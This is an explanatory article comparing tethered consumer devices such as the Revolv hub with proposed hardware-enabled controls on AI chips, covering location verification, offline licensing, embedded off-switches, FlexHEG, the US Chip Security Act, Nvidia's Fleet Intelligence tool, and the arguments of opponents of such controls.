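# What tethered consumer devices teach about hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

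## What a tethered device is, and why AI chips are compared with one

The Revolv hub was a $300 box that ran the lights, heating and motion sensors in its owners' homes. It stopped working on 15 May 2016 because Nest, the Google subsidiary behind it, had decided to end support. Nest told customers in a notice quoted by Vice that the "Revolv app won't open and the hub won't work."

The Revolv hub had a tether, a lasting technical link through which someone other than the owner can check, restrict, change or disable a device after its sale. The controller is whoever holds that power. Nest was the hub's controller, but a controller can also be a lender, a government or, so far only in proposals, a treaty body. Several proposals for governing advanced AI would put a similar link into AI accelerators (AI chips for short), the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. The main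 reason for the comparison is that there are about two decades of experience with such links in consumer devices and very little in AI chips.

Some definitions of tethering are narrower. Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020) reports that Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor, treats it as a business strategy in which a seller makes a product depend on the company for its ordinary use. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Tethers* applies the word to features that work only by connecting to a restricted set of servers. Both definitions fit the Revolv hub, but neither quite fits two cases that the broader definition covers: a car that drives normally until a lender sends a signal that stops it from starting, and a chip that computes whatever its owner likes and only reports its location.

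### Four powers

A tether may give its controller any of four powers, and a device can have one without the others.

The weakest power is the ability to identify a device, which means telling it apart from every other unit of the same model and knowing that it is genuine. A printed serial number is not enough, since anyone can copy it. The second weakest is the ability to receive reports from the device, as when a home thermostat sends its settings to the maker's server. A controller with only these two powers can learn about the device but cannot act on it.

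The power to decide whether a device may operate is stronger. According to the GNU Project, versions of Microsoft Office current in 2017 had to connect to Microsoft's servers at least every 31 days, or they would only display and print documents. The last power is the ability to change or disable the device remotely.

Disabling a device and withholding its permit look the same to the device's owner, but they work differently. Nest's notice described a software update that would stop the hub, while according to the GNU Project's entry, the hub stopped because a server it relied on was shut down. An owner may avoid an update by unplugging the network cable, but unplugging it causes a permit that has to be renewed to lapse. Engineers call a device fail-closed if it stops when it cannot reach its controller and fail-open if it keeps working.

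Writers on AI chips use similar categories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Identification and reports serve monitoring and verification, while permission and disablement serve enforcement.

### The parts underneath

All four powers rest on a few components, which are much the same in a phone and in a data-centre processor.

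The first is a secret key. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a different private key in each chip, in circuitry that can sign messages with the key but will not reveal it to any software, including the owner's. Each private key has a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer keeps a record of the public keys, so a valid signature shows which chip produced it.

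Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. The maker signs each version with a private key that only it holds, and builds the matching public key into every chip. When the chip starts, it uses the public key to check the signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. This check, usually called secure boot, blocks malware and also stops the owner from removing a restriction that the maker put in the firmware.

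A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, even on an administrator's orders. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells a closely related technology, the trusted execution environment, under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that two governments could use such an environment to run only code that both have approved, without either seeing the other's sensitive data.

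Remote attestation puts these parts together to show a distant party which chip it is dealing with and what software the chip is running. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. A server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together with its private key, and sends back the result.
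4. The server checks the signature against the public key on record and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The random number stops anyone from recording a genuine answer and replaying it later. The fingerprint identifies the firmware but does not show that the firmware is free of flaws. The whole scheme also depends on keeping the keys secret. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the chip's private key the main security issue in remote location checks, because whoever extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If every chip has its own key, stealing one compromises only that chip. Theft of the maker's signing key would be far worse, since every chip that trusts the key would accept firmware signed by the thief.

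The last part is the server, where the controller keeps its records and makes its decisions. Some devices need the server for every action, while others need it once a month, or only until they have received a permit with an expiry date.

AI chips already contain many of these parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) defines a "hardware-enabled mechanism" as a function that serves a policy goal and is built into the hardware used to develop and run AI. According to the paper, such a mechanism does not always require a new chip design, and changes to firmware or drivers may be enough if the hardware already has secure boot or a trusted execution environment.

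### From tethered appliances to the tethered economy

The vocabulary comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, a chapter of his book *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) argued that the personal computer owed its success to being "generative", meaning that anyone could write new software for it and share it. The same openness let in malicious code, and he expected frightened users to switch to closed devices such as the iPhone, the games console and the TiVo video recorder. He called these devices appliances because they were easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because their vendors could easily change them remotely, long after the sale.

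Zittrain granted that buyers gain from this. Unlike an old toaster, a tethered device can receive new features overnight, along with fixes for newly discovered security holes. But such devices are "rented instead of owned, even if one pays up front", because the vendor can change them at any moment.

Zittrain's larger worry was what he called regulability, which he illustrated with a patent case. TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, and won before a Texas jury. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had at home. The boxes regularly called EchoStar for updates, so the company could disable the function with one update, without anyone having to enter customers' homes. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold pending appeal and no customer had lost the recording function,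 so the case shows what a court thought it could order, not a harm anyone had suffered. He concluded that a government can reach everyone who uses such devices by regulating only the few companies that control them.

He thought this was a bad development on balance, because strict enforcement applies a regulator's mistakes as fully as its sound decisions, and a device that courts in a free country can control can also be controlled elsewhere by a government that answers to no court. He also noted that most earlier "trusted systems", software meant to limit what buyers did with songs and books, had failed because users cracked them or the market rejected them. On the Technology Liberation Front blog, the policy analyst Adam Thierer accused him of posing a false choice, since tethered and open devices could coexist.

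A decade later, the concern had moved from the future of the internet to the position of the buyer. In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019) asked readers to imagine every purchase being as complicated as choosing a mobile phone, with buyers having to consider the ongoing cost of service, whether the product works with others, and whether they can switch providers. They accept that tethered products bring "the benefits of connection", but argue that these products also tie buyers to the seller in a relationship that never ends and becomes extractive, leaving them more like the captive customers of an amusement park than participants in a competitive market. Legal rights may count for little once automatic enforcement replaces legal process. According to Case Western Reserve University, one of their proposed remedies would give buyers their own kill switch to disconnect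 the tether.

Their abstract describes the benefits only in general terms, but *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) gives examples of what owners can gain. Remote updates fix bugs and close security holes, and a 2018 Tesla update shortened a car's braking distance by nineteen feet. Lenders who can disable a car remotely may also lend to people they would otherwise turn away. Crootof objects that the same power can injure people when a working car or medical device abruptly stops, and that contract and tort law shield the company responsible.

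In consumer markets, the controller usually has a commercial motive. In *Fighting for the Right to Repair* (Communications of the ACM), Perzanowski lists practices such as blocking resale, selling subscriptions to features already built into the product, and restraining repair. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) complained of similar conduct when they asked the US Federal Trade Commission for guidance on "software tethering".

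### What compute governance is for

Zittrain feared easy enforcement through a handful of companies, and advocates of compute governance want something close to that. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking or limiting access to the chips it needs ("compute" means computing power). It has at least four aims, which require different powers.

One purpose is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari points out that these rules depend on abilities they do not provide, including checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting diversion, the movement of chips through third countries to users the rules exclude. Reports of a chip's identity and location would partly fill that gap. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable reports might keep the controls narrower, since the United States would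 have less reason to extend them to every country smugglers might use.

Another is to detect very large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures from the developers themselves and had no independent technical way to check them.

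Verifying international agreements is harder, because the suspected party may be a state that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart examine how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was complying with an agreement about AI development. Most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used, but they stress that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for the missing technology. A tether is therefore not the only way to verify compliance.

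The last aim is to be able to halt dangerous development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include kill switches. The paper's own last resort is the simpler approach of cutting the power to existing chips and stopping the production of new ones. The operator can cut the power from a single point if every chip is in a monitored building, and governments can stop production because so few plants make the chips. A remote off-switch presumably adds most where chips are outside such buildings, or where nobody trusts the operator to cut the power.

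### Why chips are the lever

Training an AI model takes computing power, data and algorithms, but anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern. Large-scale use is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can exclude customers because chips are physical. The computing power of chips is measurable, and very few firms make them.

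Very few companies control key steps in making advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. A government that persuaded a handful of companies could therefore put a new feature into nearly every new AI chip. This might have little effect on other electronics, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

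The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to govern. The data centres described in the same paper cost billions of dollars and house hundreds of thousands of processors, which implies a cost of roughly ten thousand dollars or more per installed chip. Sales of such expensive chips leave invoices, and adding a security component raises the price of each chip by only a small percentage.

AI chips are easier to count as they leave the factory than afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. When Epoch AI catalogued the largest data centres from public sources, the facilities it identified held only 15% of the total. Control through hardware may also weaken. Ansari warns that more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites both erode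 it, and that chipmaking will not stay concentrated indefinitely.

### Differences between the two cases

A data-centre chip and a home hub may share the same kinds of keys, signed firmware and servers, but any inference from one to the other must account for several differences between them.

| | Tethered consumer device | AI chip under compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A household or individual, usually without technical or legal staff | A cloud company, AI developer or government with engineers and lawyers |
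| Price | From tens of dollars for a gadget to tens of thousands for a car | Around ten thousand dollars or more per installed chip; billions for a large data centre |
| Number of units | Up to many millions of a single product, scattered among homes | About 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten report, many of them in large clusters |
| Physical access | The owner has the device at home; the controller rarely sees it again | The owner, possibly a hostile state with a laboratory, has the chip; inspectors might have access too |
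| Controller | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes a lender | The manufacturer, a government, a treaty body or some combination |
| Purpose | Updates, revenue, copy protection, repossession | Export enforcement, detection of large training runs, verification of agreements, the ability to halt development |
| Harm if the control fails | If someone defeats it, the seller loses money; if it stops a device wrongly, the owner loses a product and may be in physical danger | If someone defeats it, diversion or a forbidden training run may go unseen; if it stops chips wrongly, a data centre and the services that depend on it may go down |

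## The controls proposed for AI chips, from location checks to off-switches

Proposed controls for AI chips range from a check on which country a chip is in to a circuit that stops the chip unless several governments agree to let it run. The controls nearest to adoption report where chips are without disabling them. The strongest have no working prototypes yet.

In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari grades each mechanism on a four-step scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working systems exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no new research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has set out a clear way to build it. Ansari based the grades on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources conflicted.

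### Where a chip is

Ping-based location verification gives the controller very little power. It needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with its own private key. As in remote attestation, the server sends a new random number and the chip returns it signed. The server times this exchange and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance to the chip.

The conversion works because the message has to go there and back, and no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, then the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

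*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Suppose the chip's reply reaches the server after 5 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, which would put the chip within about 500 km of the server. It travels about 300 km per millisecond through air, which raises the limit to about 750 km. The delay doesn't show which route the signal took, and a smuggler might set up a radio link, so a controller who wants certainty has to use the larger figure.

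In practice, cables bend, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. All of this makes *t* longer and the circle around the server wider. An owner who deliberately delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away than it is, because no reply can arrive sooner than light allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a Singapore server would wait at least 17 milliseconds for a reply from a chip there, and the chip could not pass for one nearby.

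The test can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from another continent or from the next street over a congested network. The controller needs servers close to where the chips should be, and how close depends on the border. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond, and signing the reply could alone take the chip that long.

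Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must lie inside every circle. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as saying the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell apart data centres in the same city.

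Ansari cites the researchers Brass and Aarne, who estimate that the method would need only several dozen landmark servers, at a total cost below $1 million over several years. They also say that Nvidia's H100 chip already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, but says a version built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, requires R&D. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) examines the viability and cost-effectiveness of such checks in more detail.

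### What a chip computes

Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. Remote attestation currently identifies the firmware a chip has loaded, and several proposals would extend it to the program the chip runs and the data it uses. Ansari suggests that a developer could use a trusted execution environment to prove to a regulator that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result, or that a training run left out a forbidden dataset, without handing over the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

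The main obstacle to workload attestation is scale. In the work that Ansari reviewed, the H100's trusted execution environment protected jobs on a single chip, while the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia had said that a later generation would support jobs on several chips. Ansari's grade for workload attestation that a regulator could rely on is "requires R&D".

Another approach is to keep records of training that inspectors can check afterwards. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, the developer saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals and records which data the model was trained on in between. A verifier picks a snapshot, repeats the training that followed it, and checks whether the result agrees with the next snapshot. In Shavit's adaptation for regulation, firmware on the chip would take the snapshots and compute a digital fingerprint of each, and inspectors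 would later examine the logs of a sample of chips. Because the verifier needs access to valuable secrets to repeat the training, Shavit proposes that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster for the job. Provably secure and efficient protocols of this kind do not exist yet, and Ansari grades them too as requiring R&D.

Metering is simpler in principle, since the chip only has to count. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. But a controller can learn little from one chip's count. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that rate, it performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, would then take 30,000 chips a little over three months.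 To detect it, a controller would have to add up the counts from all 30,000 without counting any work twice, and establish that the chips were all training the same model, since they could reach a similar total by serving customers.

Signals from outside the chip may help with that last problem. Ansari describes software that used measurements such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who disguise their work.

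The H100's counters have a similar weakness. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. A tamper-resistant meter requires R&D. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

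Another proposal would let each chip run at full speed but limit how many can work together. Chips in an approved group, or pod, could exchange data freely, while traffic to any chip outside the pod would stay below a fixed rate. A version the US Commerce Department put out for comment set the rate at one gigabyte per second. Ansari calls such chips speculative and doubts that the limit would stay useful for long, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

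### Permits that expire

Offline licensing lets the controller stop a chip. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid permit, which somebody has to keep renewing.

A permit needs to name the chip, since otherwise an owner could copy one permit onto many chips. It also needs a one-time number, so that nobody can load it twice, and an allowance, which sets how long or how much the chip may compute. The authoriser signs all three. The chip checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer built in, then adds the allowance to a protected counter, which runs down as the chip works.

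The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no connection between renewals. An owner with an isolated data centre could bring the permits in on a memory stick. The chip is still fail-closed because the permits expire.

The allowance can be a length of time or an amount of computation. A time limit requires a clock that the owner cannot stop or set back. A limit on computation requires only a counter, and an idle chip does not use up its allowance. At the rate in the metering example, an allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> operations would last about 29 days. A smuggled chip keeps running until its last permit is used up, so smaller allowances stop it sooner, but they also require every honest owner to go back to the authoriser more often.

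Versions of the scheme differ in what happens when a permit expires. In the version Ansari takes from a report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, a chip without a valid permit falls back to 1% of its computing performance. In others, the chip stops altogether. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip loses functions if it cannot verify its location. An authoriser could get much the same result by refusing to renew the permit of any chip that fails a location check.

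Intel On Demand, which keeps some processor features locked until the customer pays for them, is a commercial precedent. It shows that large customers will buy processors with this kind of lock, though Intel did not have to design it to withstand a foreign government. Ansari makes a similar distinction, grading licensing that uses the security hardware in today's chips as near-term and licensing that could resist a state in possession of the chips as requiring R&D. The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Ansari grades remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would refuse to depend on a switch controlled by another country.

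### Petrie's embedded off-switch

If the licence check sits in one place on the chip, anyone who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes repeating the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread among the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If enough blocks halt, the chip's results are useless.

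Each block works independently, as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the operation it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. The owner collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, if it approves.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
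5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block halts.

Engineers call this a dead man's switch because it acts when a signal fails to arrive. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence. Nonces are 128 bits long, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, of them. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce would match any of them is about 10<sup>−25</sup>. (That is Petrie's figure for the probability. A footnote in the paper assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make it ten times smaller still.)

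Petrie's main design also has no secret on the chip to steal. In a location check, the chip has to prove its identity, so it must hold a private key. In a licence check, the authoriser holds the private key and proves its identity to the chip, so the chip needs only a public key, which Petrie would wire permanently into every block.

The blocks would take up little room on the chip. Each block's signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need about 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

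Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on one chip, so that a flaw in one would not unlock the rest. One kind replaces the random number with a permanent counter, in case the random-number generator is faulty. Another uses no cryptography, in case somebody breaks the signature scheme. In this second kind, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and each licence consists of the 50 bits selected by the block's nonce. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, half of the total. To forge the next licence, the owner would on average have to guess 25 unseen bits, which could take 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about 34 million. If the block accepts one attempt per second, that would take roughly a year for a single block.

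Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips can keep running while engineers repair a broken connection to the authoriser, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so after a blackout even an honest owner would need a new licence for every block on every chip in the data centre before work could resume.

Ansari judges that embedded off-switches still require R&D. Chipmakers could build the off-switch blocks from standard components, but only into new chips, which take years to design. Replacing the old chips would take even longer. Petrie and colleagues had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware as the quickest route, because it would use security hardware that chips already have. Petrie now considers that version vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point. The embedded design is meant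 to stop a secret project with a budget of around a billion dollars, with stopping a state as a more ambitious goal.

### FlexHEG and shared control

A permit determines whether a chip runs. FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), also designed by Petrie and colleagues, would let the controller set rules about what it runs as well. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The guarantee processor monitors every instruction and every transfer of data to and from the AI chip. It encrypts data leaving the enclosure, counts operations, and checks time-limited licences. If sensors detect a break-in, it wipes its secrets, and it can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

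Because all traffic passes through one point, the guarantee processor could produce records of how much computation went into a model and what data the developer used. It could also help show that something did not happen, such as a secret training run, if the owner accounted for everything the chip computed over a period.

Ansari judges one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down. FlexHEG's designers write that they are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They expect a high standard of physical security to take several years. Ansari again assigns the grade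 "requires R&D".

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require signatures from all of a group of governments or from a majority. If all must sign, any one government can stop the chips by refusing, once the existing allowances are used up. If a majority is enough, a government that wants a halt has to persuade others to refuse too. *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, includes a halt that either the United States or China could call, and a licence requiring both countries' signatures is one way to build it. Ansari grades shared cryptographic control as speculative because there is no prototype and nobody has settled questions such as what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

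### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing that nobody has diverted them. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*).

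The text of the Chip Security Act has changed considerably. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a marked-up substitute from July 2025, shows the changes, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the bill of May 2025 with the committee's version. The most recent full text is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which was offered as an addition to the annual defence bill for 2027.

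| Version | Deadline for the first mechanisms | Stronger mechanisms later | Reports of suspected diversion or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days after enactment | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Compulsory within 180 days |
| 15 July 2025, draft substitute | One year | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Compulsory within one year |
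| 26 March 2026, committee version | One year | Commerce may require them | The final rule, due within one year, must include a reporting duty |
| 28 June 2026, amendment to the defence bill | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days and draft rules at 270 | Commerce may require them | The final rule, due within one year, may include a reporting duty |

The original bill left the kind of mechanism open. The Senate version as introduced, in the text from the U.S. Congress, defines it only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. From July 2025 the House text has a menu. In the June 2026 wording, a "chip security mechanism" may be any of the following:

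- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another body that Commerce trusts (an American company has to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips);
- ping-based location verification with a landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

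The Commerce Department chooses among these and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. Audits and company attestations involve no tether, so the Act could take full effect without giving anyone a new link to any chip. The definition calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to this because an owner with notice can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

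Under one clause, nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a set area.) The July 2025 draft has nearly the same wording. On a plain reading, the clause means that the Act does not order an off-switch, but does not forbid one either. A neighbouring clause preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce has under export law. The Act also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it exempts chips in the United States.

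Within two years of enactment, and every year for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess whether to improve the first set of mechanisms. It could then require the improvements within two years of completing an assessment. The July 2025 mark-up includes, among the methods to assess, workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would cover remote disablement. Both had been removed by June 2026, although Huizenga's text retains a catch-all for any other method that Commerce considers appropriate. The same text lets Commerce waive the requirements if it finds that they would unduly burden American competitiveness, that the mechanisms are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers are insufficient. It must give Congress 30 days' notice.

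The Chip Security Act's prospects depend on the defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill in July 2026, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 18 November Rehman described it as still under negotiation, with the final text due in December. If the June wording became law at the end of 2026, Commerce's report would be due in summer 2027 and the first mechanisms at the end of that year. Second-round mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all.

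Industry has disputed whether the tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking. Foster is the only source for this claim, and Newsroom America, which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

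### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, within three weeks of Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It uses communication delays and server operating data to judge whether the chips are at their authorised locations. Software-based location checking has thus moved beyond the "near-term" grade that Ansari gave it in April.

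The tool's reach is still small. A hundred thousand chips is about 0.5% of the worldwide count of frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The requirement doesn't cover American providers or the established cloud companies, and Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Because the requirement is Nvidia's own rule, the company could tighten or drop it without a vote in Congress. As with most consumer devices, the manufacturer has control, but here it only receives reports.

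Those reports cannot reveal every way around export controls. A chip may be in Malaysia, its documented location, while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department has separate new rules on remote access, which Martin says particularly affect business in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia announced on the same day that it would apply those rules to servers worldwide.

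## Three views of what the consumer record implies for AI chips

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement against remote controls in chips, fifteen months before it announced that some customers would have to use its location tool. The statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Others in the dispute also argue from consumer products, and some reach the opposite conclusion. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points out that customers can follow a pizza to their door while the United States loses track of its most advanced chips. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which announces a research grant programme, cites the iPhone's block on apps from outside Apple's store and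 Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as examples of hardware that already enforces rules.

Opponents of controls on AI chips treat the consumer record as a warning. Supporters reply that AI chips differ too much from consumer goods for the warning to apply, or that the familiar consumer examples support tracking. Conditional supporters, who want some controls but not others, use the record as a guide to design. Most of these writers mention consumer devices only in passing, and none makes the full argument for their side.

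### The record as a warning

The opponents' argument runs as follows:

1. People who have a device in their hands and enough motivation can defeat or deceive a control built into it.
2. The control therefore misses the people it is meant to stop, while honest owners bear its costs.
3. A control that can locate or stop a chip gives attackers a new way to locate or stop it too.
4. Once the control exists, its controller can use it for purposes nobody mentioned at the start.
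5. Buyers who see these risks will turn to suppliers whose chips have no such control.
6. Therefore, governments should not require such controls in AI chips and should enforce export rules by other means.

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave a general version of this argument in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He said nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody wants to forbid. Manufacturers can instead build an ordinary computer with extra software that monitors the owner and overrides their commands. Doctorow expected one industry after another to ask for such software, as record and film companies already had. His argument bears most directly on proposals like FlexHEG, where a second processor would have to tell permitted computation from forbidden, and less on location checks, which don't have to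 recognise any program.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, also objects to location checks. It says that owners can easily spoof a device's self-reported location, and that timing methods are complex and often unreliable. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer 2025) adds that an owner could route pings through proxy networks. But a proxy only adds delay, which cannot make a distant chip look close, so this objection is stronger against checks that rely on a chip's network address.

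A correct location may also reveal little about who is using a chip or for what. Hoefer's example is a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Smugglers already hide the final user behind resellers in third countries and complicated financing. Honest companies would have to pay for the tracking and deal with false alarms, which Hoefer calls "regulatory theater". He prefers better vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers, closer monitoring of cloud services and more diplomacy with allies.

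The security objection is that attackers can use whatever the controller can use. Nvidia calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers" and lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its processors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that American and allied governments buy the same chips, so an enemy who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive military systems are. If the mechanism could also disable chips, people might die when a hospital or safety system stopped. Both organisations cite as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States promoted in the 1990s. However, the Act would cover only advanced chips in certain export categories, and Nvidia doesn't say how many of the machines it lists contain them.

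Opponents expect the power to grow because changing software is much easier than recalling hardware. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, quotes a 2024 report in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks whether governments could deploy changes to export regulations "through a simple software update, backed by secure hardware". CNAS would see this as an advantage of the technology. An opponent would point out that the rules for a chip could then change after a customer had bought it.

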